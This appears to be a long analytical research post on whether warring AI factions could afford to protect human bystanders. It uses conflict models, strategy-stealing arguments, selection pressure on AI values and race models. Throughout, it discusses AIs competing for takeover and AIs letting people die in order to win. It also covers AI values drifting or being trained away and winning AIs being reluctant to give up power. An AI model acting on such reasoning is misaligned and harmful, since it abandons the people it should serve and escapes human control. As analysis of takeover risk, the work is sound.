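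Attacks fell from an average of 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages, but only from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. Lyall attributes a 24% reduction to the shelling and found no sign that the rebels had moved their attacks to neighbouring villages. He estimates that the strikes, which killed at least 265 people, saved the lives of about 71 Russian soldiers and allied militiamen.

#### Why the findings conflict

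Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Kocher and his colleagues point out that rebels who fully control a village have no need to attack there, so fewer attacks can mean they are losing or have won. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Condra and Shapiro also counted attacks and found the opposite of what Lyall found.

The way the rebels were organised probably matters more. Chechen groups recruited and fought close to home, so villagers who blamed them for the shelling could press them to stop. The Viet Cong had a national hierarchy and support from North Vietnam, and a single village had little influence over them. Whether terror works or backfires may depend on whether its victims can restrain the fighters.

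Lyall also notes that his result covers only 90 days, doesn't show who wins the war, and compares shelling with no shelling rather than with a serious effort to win people over. *The Bombing of Hospitals and Rebel Responses in Civil War* (2025), a study of Syria, still describes the research on targeting civilians as contradictory. Most of the evidence here suggests that killing civilians hurts an army that is trying to control a population, but armies don't reliably lose because of it.

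### How much of this applies to AI factions

In Vietnam, Iraq and Chechnya, the stronger side's main problem was finding its enemy, and civilians often knew where the enemy was. An AI faction's solar farms and factories would be visible from orbit, so people could tell a rival little about them that its satellites couldn't see. People might matter more at the start, when the AIs still ran in data centres with human staff who could report what they were doing or cut the power. Enlistment and resistance would also matter less than in past wars, because an extra million recruits would add little to a faction that can build a million armed drones.

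Restraint in those wars also demanded much less than protection would. For the Coalition, it mostly meant accepting more danger to its own soldiers, not feeding and sheltering everyone in the country while the enemy destroyed the farmland. Even strong evidence that the benefits of restraint outweigh its burdens would not show the same for protection.

The studies also leave out the protector's most dangerous competitor, a faction that uses violence only against people suspected of helping its enemy. Stathis Kalyvas, who co-wrote the Vietnam study, calls this selective violence and distinguishes it from indiscriminate violence. Selective violence gives people a reason to obey, while indiscriminate violence tends to fail because people can't make themselves safer by staying out of the fight.

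A non-protector could threaten to kill those who work for its rival and spare those who work for it. A protector that would never harm bystanders can't make that threat, so frightened people might help its rival even if they would prefer the protector to win. The protector's advantage is therefore smaller against a rival that kills selectively than against one that kills everyone.

### When protection becomes a net cost

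Let C be what a faction spends on protection in a year. Let H be the extra help it receives from people because it protects them, and let R be the losses they would inflict on it if it did not. Protection is a net cost when

C > H + R.

Today the inequality would fail by a wide margin, because a faction that let most of humanity die would lose the workforce that keeps its machines running. Once machines can do everything people do, and can defend themselves against anything people try, H and R are close to zero and protecting people is a net loss for the faction. At some point before then, protection stops being a net benefit.

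Early help is worth more than late help because a faction can invest it and build on the gains for longer. As an invented example, suppose protection uses a fixed amount equal to 5% of a faction's initial output, while human help is worth 20% of initial output at first and halves each time industry doubles. Beyond two doublings, the help is worth less than the amount protection uses. The protector still ends up about 5% larger than an otherwise similar rival that neither protects people nor receives their help, because its early gains have kept growing. If protection instead used a constant 5% of output, the protector would fall behind the rival after just under three doublings, and the gap would keep widening.

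If protecting people strengthens a faction on balance, it probably does so while industry is growing slowly. Binder's doubling times of about a year or less assume that robots already do all human work, so by the time industry grows that fast, people have little bargaining power from their labour. While factions still depend on human workers, growth is slower and a month's delay matters less.

Human weapons could extend the period in which human allies are useful, since a nuclear-armed state might remain dangerous after its workers had become unnecessary. A protector could therefore gain from its human allies in the first years of a contest, but in a fully automated race, protecting people would reduce whatever lead it had built by then.

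## Whether protection can be postponed until the contest is over

The second premise of the argument is that a faction that protects bystanders cannot wait until it has won to start protecting them. A faction can postpone acting on many other values, which is a good answer to the general fear that competition eliminates them.

### The Eudaimonians and the Locusts

Carl Shulman made the case for waiting in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that set out at about the same time to colonise an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for people with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would do almost as well as the Locusts, because they could also expand at nearly full speed and put off building homes until they had reached the farthest galaxies within range.

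The Eudaimonians only have to carry an instruction. Each of their probes already needs a controlling AI, astronomical records and a library of technology, which might come to many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). A description of their goals might add one part in a billion to that. Data storage would weigh little compared with a probe's engines and factories, so Shulman suggested that the instruction might slow the probe by only a trillionth. By the time a Locust probe had travelled ten billion light years, a Eudaimonian probe would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which would matter far less than chance differences in the distances between stars.

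The argument also depends on the reachable universe being finite. If it went on forever, even an advantage of a trillionth would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians and take almost everything beyond them. The argument depends on accurate copying too. Animals pass on their genes with errors, but a computer can compare several copies of a file and correct any mistakes, so a probe could arrive with the same goals it set out with.

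One reader of Shulman's post agreed but noted that the plan takes a great deal of foresight and self-control. Another pointed out that the Eudaimonians must be able to defend what they capture without spending everything on weapons. Otherwise the contest never ends and they never get to act on their values.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, put a similar idea in general terms. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence", which they can later use for whatever they want. The name comes from a game theory proof that the second player in some symmetric games can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could use the same strategy and win instead. If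 the assumption holds, a group that starts with half the world's resources should end up with about half the influence over the long-run future, whatever it values.

The assumption draws on a symmetry argument by Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher. In her *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, each player chooses an action, and the game then divides one unit of resources among them. The division can also depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows in advance. The game treats all players alike, so if two players swapped actions, they would swap shares. Suppose that a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than one, and that it knows the strategy of everyone outside it. Taylor proves that the coalition can then secure an expected share of at least

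(k − 1)/k,

whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

When k is three, for example, the coalition has two-thirds of the players and faces the remaining third. It splits into two groups, each as large as the remaining third, and each group independently copies the opponent's strategy. All three groups then use the same strategy, so each expects a third of the resources and the coalition expects two-thirds. When k is two, the theorem covers two equal factions, either of which can secure half the resources by copying the other.

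A faction with less than half gets no such guarantee. Taylor shows this with a game in which each player picks a number, and only those who pick the most popular number share the resources. A majority coalition can secretly choose a random number and have all its members pick it. If there are 100 numbers, an outsider has a 1% chance of picking the same one, so the whole minority can expect at most 1% of the resources, even if it includes nearly half the players.

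A short delay can therefore deprive a protector of the theorem's guarantee, though it might still win. If industry doubles every year, a 30-day pause leaves the protector with about 48.5% of the two factions' combined industry. A commenter on Taylor's post also found games in which even a coalition of nearly two-thirds of the players can't secure more than half the resources.

Copying is also harder in practice than in the theorem. As Taylor notes, the best way to gather resources depends on circumstances such as location. A faction whose territory is mostly desert can't copy what a rival does with its ports.

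### Why living people are the hard case

Even perfect copying wouldn't save bystanders. If one faction covers its farmland with solar panels and the other does the same, each keeps half of the world's industry, as the strategy-stealing assumption predicts, but the people who depended on the farmland starve. The assumption concerns influence over the future, and a faction can keep all of its influence while losing the people it cares about.

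In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished between labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. A faction could make its labour as efficient as any rival's and still have human bystanders to protect. Carlsmith listed the need to protect frail biological humans as a possible "unique vulnerability" of good values. The Eudaimonians don't have this problem, because the people they care about don't exist yet.

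Christiano himself listed human fragility among the ways the assumption could fail. A pathogen can kill a protector's people but not a rival's machines, so the protector can't respond in kind. He also listed scruples about how to gain resources. A faction that refuses to use pathogens is at a disadvantage even if its own people are safe in shelters.

Christiano suggested simplifying the problem by considering only people's long-term preferences. An AI that cared more about the long term than people do would then gain a one-time advantage that wouldn't keep growing. Wei Dai, who debated the post with him at length, called this too glib, because humanity could lose much of what the universe has to offer even from a one-time advantage. The simplification also leaves out a protector's main concern, since keeping today's people alive is a near-term preference. The one-time advantage resembles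 the effect of a single pause, which can be slight or very large depending on how fast industry doubles.

Dai raised another difficulty for factions that take orders from humans. If an AI defers to people's judgement, it may be unable to copy strategies that are too complex or subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that people wouldn't need to choose the strategies. They could tell the AI to gain influence and keep them in control of it. But they would then have to trust the AI to decide how much danger to bystanders was acceptable along the way.

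#### Other values that are hard to postpone

Jim Buhler argues that a concern to prevent suffering is also hard to postpone. His *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* holds that competition to colonise space favours the values that best promote expansion. He accepts the argument that many other values could wait, which he calls the "convergent preemptive colonization argument".

In a later post, he compared two groups that both want to create happiness, only one of which also minds causing suffering. If unrestrained expansion causes some suffering for every ten units of happiness, only the concerned group has a reason to slow down. It can't leave all its precautions until the race is over, because it has to plan in advance how to avoid terrible conflicts with others it meets and check whether the software it uses to expand can suffer.

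Buhler is very unsure how strong the selection effect would be. One commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* thought it would be fairly weak within a civilisation, because selection requires many different agents to compete over a long period, with the winners gaining influence or multiplying. The commenter added that the people now trying to control advanced AI seemed greedier than average, but not drastically so. Buhler answered that the race for space hasn't begun, and that once it does, cautious people who join a reckless project to restrain it would gradually lose their places because they slow it down.

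Another commenter suggested that the outcome depends on how many routes lead to advanced technology. If the only route requires something a civilisation finds abhorrent, a civilisation that refuses to take it will lose to one that does, but if there are several routes, it can choose another. Shelters might give protectors another route by letting them build without limits and still keep people alive.

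Buhler's cautious colonists would also have to stay cautious throughout their expansion, which could last billions of years, whereas a protector needs to protect bystanders only until the contest ends or the bystanders are out of danger.

### Storing people

Brain scans would make protecting people more like the values a faction can postpone, because a scanned person would be data, much like the instructions in Shulman's probes. But to scan everyone in 30 days, the faction would need to scan about 270 million people a day.

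Nobody knows what this would cost, but suppose each scan kept one machine busy for a day, and each machine cost as much as Binder's $30,000 robot. The machines would then cost about $8 trillion, which is roughly 7% of the world economy's current yearly output, or 14% of the yearly output of a faction that controls half of it. If the faction's industry grew tenfold first, the same machines would take 1.4% of its yearly output, so the faction would gain by waiting for as long as people could survive outside.

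A faction could postpone even the scanning by preserving brains until after the war. Companies already store several hundred bodies and heads at very low temperatures, although nobody has revived one. Eight billion brains would fit in a cube about 220 metres on each side, not counting containers and cooling. But a frozen brain has no backup, whereas a faction could keep copies of a scan in every data centre it owned, and a rival would have to find and destroy them all.

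Storage has disadvantages too. A rival that captured a copy could also pressure a faction that cares about people by threatening to run the copy in terrible conditions. And stored people can't operate power stations or fight, so a faction that stored its workforce before robots could replace it would lose the help that makes protection worthwhile early in a contest.

#### Keeping the species without keeping everyone

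A faction that cared about humanity as a species, and not about each person, could do much less. It could shelter, for example, 10,000 people, or one in every 800,000 now alive, and store everyone's genome. At under a gigabyte each, eight billion genomes would fit in about six exabytes, no more data than Shulman imagined a probe carrying. After winning, the faction could create new people from these records, but it could not bring back those who had died.

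Keeping a few thousand people alive in shelters would hardly slow a faction, even in a close race. So if at least one strong faction cares about the human species, competition threatens most people's lives more than it threatens the survival of the species. That faction would still have to win, or hide its shelters well enough that the winner didn't destroy them.

#### Whether storage is good enough

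Whether a faction should store people depends on how it values a revived copy and how much its chance of winning suffers if it keeps people alive instead. Let p₀ be its chance of winning if it stores everyone and fights without restraint, and p₁ its chance if it protects living people throughout. Suppose that people survive only if the faction wins, and that it values reviving a stored person at a fraction v of keeping the same person alive. Storage then saves more of what it values when

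v > p₁/p₀.

Let v be the value a faction places on storing people, relative to protecting them alive. If protecting them reduces the faction's chance of winning from 50% to 40%, it should store them only if v is above 0.8. If protection reduces the chance to 10%, the threshold falls to 0.2. A faction that shares what Soares takes to be the common view, that most of these outcomes amount to death, would put v near zero and never choose storage.

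Competition might therefore favour protectors that are easily satisfied. In his 2023 exchange with Christiano, Soares argued that there are many ways to care about the preferences of weaker beings, and that most of them wouldn't give people what they actually want. A faction content to store copies of people or their genomes would need fewer resources for protection than one that insisted on keeping people alive, so it would be more likely to win. The winner could then be a faction that cares about humans in some sense but does something to them that most would have refused.

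Many people would probably refuse to be scanned, and they would still need shelter. If supporting everyone would leave a faction 10% smaller than its rival, supporting only the one person in ten who refused would leave it about 1% smaller, plus the delay from scanning the rest. Scanning people by force might remove the need to support them. But by Greenblatt's standard, anyone who wouldn't have accepted scanning even on reflection would count as having died.

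More people might agree to be scanned if they expected to starve otherwise, though consent given under that threat would be doubtful. They would also have to trust the faction to revive them. A non-protector could also promise to revive people, then delete the scans once it had won.

### Selection on values and selection on conduct

If a faction postpones its values without storing anyone, the bystanders die, but the faction may still care about people after it wins. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a reason to doubt that it would. He argued that natural selection doesn't require genes and could shape any population whose members vary and compete, including AIs. Companies and armies will copy the AIs that work best. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will tend to do better and spread. AIs might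 also go through millions or billions of generations within a human lifetime.

Hendrycks defines selfishness by what an animal or AI does, whatever its intentions. Lions that kill another male's cubs spread their own genes without meaning to. By this definition, a faction that let people die in order to win would be selfish even if it regretted every death. His examples therefore give good reason to expect selection to act on conduct. He goes further and concludes that the most influential AIs will probably have no motivation to cooperate with humans, which would require their concern for humans to disappear.

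It is uncertain how far the comparison with evolution holds. The philosophical paper *The Selfish Machine* agrees that altruism evolves only under specific conditions, but notes that some optimists think AIs will escape these pressures because they don't share the limitations of biological brains. Beren Millidge's *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) questions whether selection would leave only one kind of winner. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others. But variety among AIs would help bystanders only if some of the surviving AIs could protect them and stay competitive.

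#### The exchange between Tyre and Greenblatt

Eli Tyre and Ryan Greenblatt discussed the same question in a 2024 forum thread on whether AIs would be slightly "nice". Tyre expected AIs to build more AIs, some of which would care about humans a little more than others. Those that were better at seizing resources and building successors like themselves would multiply. After many generations, AIs would have whatever values had been fittest early on, and slight concern for humans would be especially likely to disappear. Tyre thought this concern would save people only if some early AIs had it and AIs learned to coordinate before many generations had passed.

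Greenblatt replied that an AI that cares about long-run power can do whatever it takes to keep that power, so selection wouldn't remove its concern for humans. He made an exception for an all-out race, as he did in his later notes. In such a race, an AI that gave humans only a millionth or a billionth of its concern might be unable to spare the resources for the shelters they would need.

Suppose that, to protect people, an AI will sacrifice at most a millionth of the resources it expects to control. It will abandon them as soon as protecting them reduces its chance of winning by more than one part in a million. In a close contest, being even 3% smaller would almost certainly reduce its chance by more than that. The AI might still care about people after winning, but almost everyone it could have protected would be dead.

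Tyre had anticipated part of this reply. He noted that selection can favour useful values or the patience to act as if one had them, and that either can make up for a lack of the other. He expected the first AIs to be short-sighted and inconsistent, like humans, so selection would act mainly on values at first and on patience later. The sooner patient AIs appeared, the more concern for humans would survive. Another commenter objected that agents focused on long-run power often die out because they neglect immediate survival. Greenblatt answered that a capable agent would see this danger and look after its survival too.

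The table shows how much difference postponement could make. It compares a line of AIs that spends a fixed share of its resources on humans in every generation with an otherwise identical line that spends nothing on them.

| Share spent per generation | Relative size after 10 generations | After 1,000 | After a million | After a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it postpones | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
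| One billionth | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 37% |
| One millionth | 100% | 99.9% | 37% | Effectively zero |
| 1% | 90% | 0.004% | Effectively zero | Effectively zero |

An AI that spends a millionth of its resources on humans faces almost no competitive pressure over a few generations, but over the billions that Hendrycks mentions, even that much spending would make it lose to its competitors. An AI that spends nothing on humans until the contest is over avoids this pressure altogether, provided that each generation passes its goals on intact.

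#### Whether goals survive a long contest

Passing goals on to successors may be harder than Shulman's argument implies. A computer can copy a file without errors, but an AI in a race would want to build successors more capable than itself, and making sure they shared its goals would take time and testing. Carlsmith pointed out that a faction that doesn't mind if its values change can avoid this work. A protector that skipped the checks to keep up might win with successors that no longer cared about humans, even if no one had gained anything by removing that concern.

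How a faction acts during the war could also change its values. Christiano argued that selection against small amounts of kindness is close to zero, but he agreed that an AI trained for long enough in situations where kindness was a serious disadvantage would eventually stop being kind. A war in which protecting bystanders loses battles would create many such situations. A faction that kept training its AIs on what had worked could gradually train out their concern for bystanders.

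It could guard against this by keeping an untouched copy of its original AI and returning control to that copy after the war. But the AIs that had won would have to be willing to give up power.

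## How large a lead makes protection affordable

Weaker sides sometimes win wars, so a faction that protects bystanders can still beat its rival even if it is 5% weaker. How much strength it can give up for protection and still have a reasonable chance of winning depends on how reliably the stronger side wins and how far ahead the faction was when it began protecting bystanders.

### From a gap in strength to a chance of winning

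Economists use a simple formula to turn two sides' strengths into chances of victory. If the protector has strength x and its rival has strength y, the protector wins with probability

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m).

The exponent m measures the decisiveness of the contest, a term from *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000). When m is close to zero, the outcome is nearly a lottery. When m is one, a side with twice its rival's strength wins two times out of three. When m is large, a side with even a slight advantage almost always wins.

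The table gives the protector's chance of winning at several sizes. The top and third rows are the ends of the range for a 30-day delay, if industry takes between four months and two years to double.

| Protector's strength relative to rival | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 49.2% | 48% | 42% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 48.7% | 46% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 84% | 45.7% | 37% | 15% | Effectively zero |
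| 50% | 33.3% | 11% | 0.1% | Effectively zero |

Nobody knows what m would be in a war between AIs. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) follows earlier work in giving conventional war an m above one and guerrilla war an m below one. Records of past battles suggest an m of roughly 0.7 for seventeenth-century Europe and 3.4 for the Second World War. Jia and Skaperdas (2011) point out in *Technologies of Conflict* that very few researchers have tried to estimate such functions from real fighting, and that the records have gaps.

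A long war between closely matched factions could be much more decisive than any battle in it. If m is 3.4, a protector that is 5% weaker still wins 46% of its battles. But if a war consisted of 101 independent battles and went to whoever won the most, the protector would win the war only about 19% of the time, the same chance as in a single contest with an m of about 28.

Jia and Skaperdas interpret m as a measure of noise, with a low m meaning luck matters a great deal. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought the formula above suited wars on an open battlefield, with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. Tireless machines watched by satellites would come closer to those conditions than human armies do.

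For wars in which the losing side has refuges, information is poor or the victor gets tired, Hirshleifer preferred a formula based on the difference between the two strengths:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x))),

where k does the work of m. Under this formula, a side with no forces keeps some chance, because the winner still has to find and seize everything it owns. The same percentage gap also becomes more dangerous as both sides grow. With k at 0.04, one of the values Hirshleifer plots, a protector with 95 units against 100 has a 45% chance. Once both have grown tenfold, to 950 and 1,000, its chance is 12%.

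Hirshleifer notes that p can also stand for each side's share of the prize. If the loser gets nothing, a protector with a p of 37% gives people a 37% chance of survival. If the two sides divide the resources, a protector with 37% of them could keep everyone alive. So could one with 0.6%, as long as it held somewhere for people to live, because their survival needs very little of what a faction could eventually reach.

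### Lanchester's square law

Contest functions leave out the fighting itself. The engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled it during the First World War, and MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, explains how his equations work. Let R and G be the sizes of a red and a green force, and let r and g be the number of enemy units that each red or green unit destroys per unit of time. Then

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

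Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. If this difference starts positive, only green can run out of units, so red wins. Each side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each unit times the square of its number of units. In MacKay's example, each green unit is three times as effective, but red has twice as many units and wins because two squared is more than three.

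Under Lanchester's law, if a protector with 95 units fights a rival with 100 equally effective units, the rival has √(100² − 95²), or about 31 units, left when the protector has none. To make the fight even, each of the protector's units would have to be about 11% more effective than its rival's. Chance plays no part in the law, so Hirshleifer treats it as a contest function with an infinite m.

In this model, fighting strength grows with the square of a side's numbers because every unit can aim at any enemy unit. The larger side fires more shots and spreads the shots it receives over more targets. If both sides instead fire blindly into an area, as artillery often does, strength grows only in proportion to numbers. The rival would then win with only 5% of its force left, and the protector could offset its smaller size with units about 5% more effective.

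Lanchester's law also assumes that everyone fights at once. If the protector could fight its rival's force in two equal halves, one after the other, it would win with about two-thirds of its units surviving. But the protector is at greater risk of being divided, because a faction that guards eight billion people has to spread its forces over much of the planet. If the rival fought the protector's 95 units in two equal halves, it would finish with 74 units instead of 31.

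Real battles don't follow the law closely. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that the law describes two isolated forces without reinforcements, and that chance makes actual engagements diverge from it. Factions that kept building machines during the war would break the assumption about reinforcements. MacKay reports that fitting such equations to past battles has produced widely varying exponents. One analysis of a range of battles implies that strength grows with the 0.7 power of numbers, not the square, so quality mattered more than quantity.

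Jia and Skaperdas summarise a study by Rotte and Schmidt of battles since 1600. In those battles, adding one to the ratio of the attacker's forces to the defender's raised the attacker's chance of success by about five percentage points, while better leadership raised it by about 45 points and better intelligence by about 26. The historians who rated the leaders knew who had won, which may have inflated those figures. Still, if anything similar holds for AIs, a protector that plans slightly better than its rival could make up for being a few per cent smaller.

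### When defence is easier than attack

To keep people alive, a protector only has to avoid defeat, which may be much easier than conquering anyone. Jia and Skaperdas describe a version of the contest function in which neither side wins unless it clearly outperforms the other. Suppose two equal factions each win a third of the time and draw the rest. With an m of 10, a protector that is 5% weaker than its rival wins only 23% of the time but avoids defeat 54% of the time.

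Strategists often express the advantage of defence as the ratio of attacking to defending spending at which an attack succeeds. If an attacker needs to spend $3 million to overcome every $1 million of defences, a protector can hold out until its rival is three times its size. If both double in size every year, the protector would have to fall 19 months behind before its rival was that large, so a month's delay would hardly matter.

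The ratio can change as both sides grow. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks. In both models, when the two sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. A defender with few resources leaves gaps, and a stronger attacker can find and exploit more of them. Once the defender has enough to cover everything, further spending by the attacker achieves much less. They give the example of the Maginot Line, which France built along part of its eastern border but not along the border with Belgium, partly because of the expense. Germany went around it. With twice the resources on both sides, the defence might have done notably better.

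Industrial growth would scale up both factions' forces in this way. A protector would be most exposed early on, when its defences were thin and protecting people would delay it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the pattern might hold for defence against swarms of drones but probably not for missile defence. If factions fought mainly with missiles, the protector might never reach the point where defence became easier.

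AI may shift the balance between attack and defence in computer networks, but it isn't clear which way. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists advantages for both sides. Attackers choose when and where to strike and need only one success, but they need time and have to get through every layer of defence. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that the most capable AI may need so much computing power that defenders can't run it across all their systems, while attackers can still run it against one.

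A faction that protects people has to guard farms, water supplies, shelters and human bodies, as well as the factories, power stations and data centres that any faction has to guard, and a rival can attack whichever is weakest. So even if defence is generally easier than attack, the protector may benefit less from that than a rival that only has to defend its machines.

### The lead condition

Suppose that the protector starts with a lead of L, measured in time, and that protection delays it by d. It is then L − d ahead of its rival. If industry doubles every D, the protector's size relative to its rival is

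2^((L − d)/D),

which is at least one as long as d is no greater than L. If the stronger side always wins, a faction can therefore protect people at no risk up to the full length of its lead. Any delay beyond that means defeat.

When the stronger side only tends to win, protection carries some risk from the first day. Putting the relative size into the contest function gives

p = 1 / (1 + 2^(−m(L − d)/D)).

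In an economy that doubles every year, a faction with a three-month lead would be 19% larger than its rival. If it lost one month by protecting people, it would be 12% larger. The table shows how this changes its chance of winning and compares it with a faction that has no lead.

| Decisiveness | Three-month lead, no protection | Three-month lead, one-month delay | No lead, one-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
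| m = 1 | 54% | 53% | 49% |
| m = 10 | 85% | 76% | 36% |
| m = 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |

Very decisive contests are best for protectors with a comfortable lead and worst for those without one. In the middle row, the faction stays ahead throughout, but protection still lowers its chance of winning by nine percentage points.

A faction might also misjudge its lead, since rivals hide what they can do. Suppose the stronger side always wins, and the faction's best estimate of its lead is three months, with a standard deviation of two months. Its chance of winning is about 93% if it doesn't delay to protect bystanders. A one-month delay reduces that to 84%, because the true lead might be less than a month. A three-day delay reduces it by less than one percentage point. If the faction wants to be 90% sure of winning, it can delay by at most about 13 days, even though its estimated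 lead is three months.

### A race in which safety is slow

The best-known model of this kind of trade-off, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), concerns precautions in AI development rather than the protection of bystanders. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a random capability c between zero and a maximum μ. The team then chooses a level of safety s between zero and one. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

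Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leading team is ahead of the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can draw level by choosing s − Δ. Winning like that is worth s − Δ to the second team, because its AI would work with only that probability. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to compete as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

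The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at full safety if its lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, it can choose a safety level of 0.6.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The average gap between the best two teams is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so it shrinks from a third of the range with two teams to a sixth with five. More information usually makes the race more dangerous too. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with an enmity of one and a μ of two.

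| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low. Such a team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is unlikely. When everyone's capability is public, even a very able leader takes risks if the second team is close behind. However, public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little. Adding teams reduces the danger if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot.

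Protection resembles safety in this model, since both slow the leader and depend on how close the next competitor is. But a disaster in the model harms every team, including the one that caused it, so the second team also takes some precautions, and a leader whose rivals have low enmity can give up more than its lead. A non-protector, however, loses nothing when bystanders die, so it can drop protection entirely, which in the model means a safety level of zero. The leader then stays ahead only if s is no greater than Δ. This is the lead condition again, and it matches the paper's result only when enmity is at its maximum.

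The model fits better if both factions care about people and disagree about something else. Each would then see winning by letting everyone die as a real loss, so the one behind might accept second place. As in the model, the more factions there are, of any kind, the smaller the leader's lead is likely to be, and the less it can do to protect bystanders without losing that lead.

### Whether there would be a contest between peers

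All this assumes that rivals of similar strength exist. Soares doubted that fights over resources would last long. In his replies under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage, one large enough to end such a conflict quickly. Christiano, who worried most about war between peers, presumably thought this was harder than Soares did.

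If Soares is right, competition itself would do little harm to bystanders. A week-long contest would be too short for industry to ruin a harvest, so a protector could compete without restraint and start protecting people after it won, provided that nobody used weapons that killed them first. People's fate would then depend on the winner's values, which Soares expected not to include any concern for humans, so they would be no safer even without competitive pressure against protecting them.

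The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have modelled whether one power or several would emerge. In their simplest model, one AI becomes capable of attack or defence before another. It starts preparing an attack, and the second AI starts preparing a defence as soon as it can. If the attack is ready first, the second AI loses all its power for good. With A for the time an attack takes to prepare, B for the time a defence takes and L for the first AI's lead, a single power results when

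A < L + B.

They work through two cases, with some random variation in each quantity. In the first, the average lead is 60 days, an attack takes six days and the defence takes three, and a single power is almost certain to emerge. In the second, the lead is 15 days, an attack takes 30 days and the defence still takes three, and the chance of a single power is only about 0.3%.

If the second AI in that last case is a protector, its delay adds to the other's lead. A three-day delay raises its risk of defeat from 0.3% to about 2%, a ten-day delay raises it to 32%, and a 30-day delay makes defeat almost certain. If the protector is the first AI, it could fall behind and still survive, because it can prepare a defence faster than its rival can prepare an attack. It is safe as long as

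d < L + A − B,

which on average allows a delay of 42 days, although its lead was only 15. This is a more generous version of the lead condition, and it applies when a faction only needs to survive. When attacks are quicker to prepare than defences, whoever is ready first can win, and the protector can't afford to lose its lead.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that attack may be quicker than defense, at least in cyberwarfare when both sides have invested little. They also expect the leading AI to attack in nearly all cases unless failure would bring a substantial penalty. An AI is more cautious if it doesn't know whether it is ahead, because it then has more reason to defend itself, or if it faces several rivals, because it must divide its resources and beat each of them. A protector would therefore be safer among many rivals that were unsure whether they were ahead than against one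 that knew it was, even though having more rivals would shrink its own lead.

The two philosophers tentatively conclude that several powers would be safer for humanity than one. If each AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner gives people a 10% chance of having a powerful AI on their side, while a large population of AIs would include many that took their side. They accept that lasting war among AIs could undo this advantage by making humanity a "civilian casualty". Competition might also reduce the share of AIs that care about people to below a tenth, because those AIs would be the ones using resources to protect them.

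### How close the leading developers are now

The gaps between today's AI companies give a rough idea of how evenly matched future factions might be. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its brief of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2, and Epoch AI found that the two roughly tied. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days that month.

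Who leads also depends on the task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a programming test, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 61.2%. On a test of office work, Gemini led with 53.9% to Fable's 51.4%.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI estimates their average lag since January 2026 at four months, or eight points on its index, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests, which developers can't see in advance, and four to six months on public ones.

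If these gaps carried over to AI factions, a leader that paused for 30 days to protect people would stay ahead of a rival four months behind, but not of its closest rival, eight days behind. It would end up 22 days behind that closest rival. If factions doubled in size every year, it would then be about 4% smaller and, with an m of 10, would have a 40% chance of winning. If protection delayed it by only three days, it would still be ahead.

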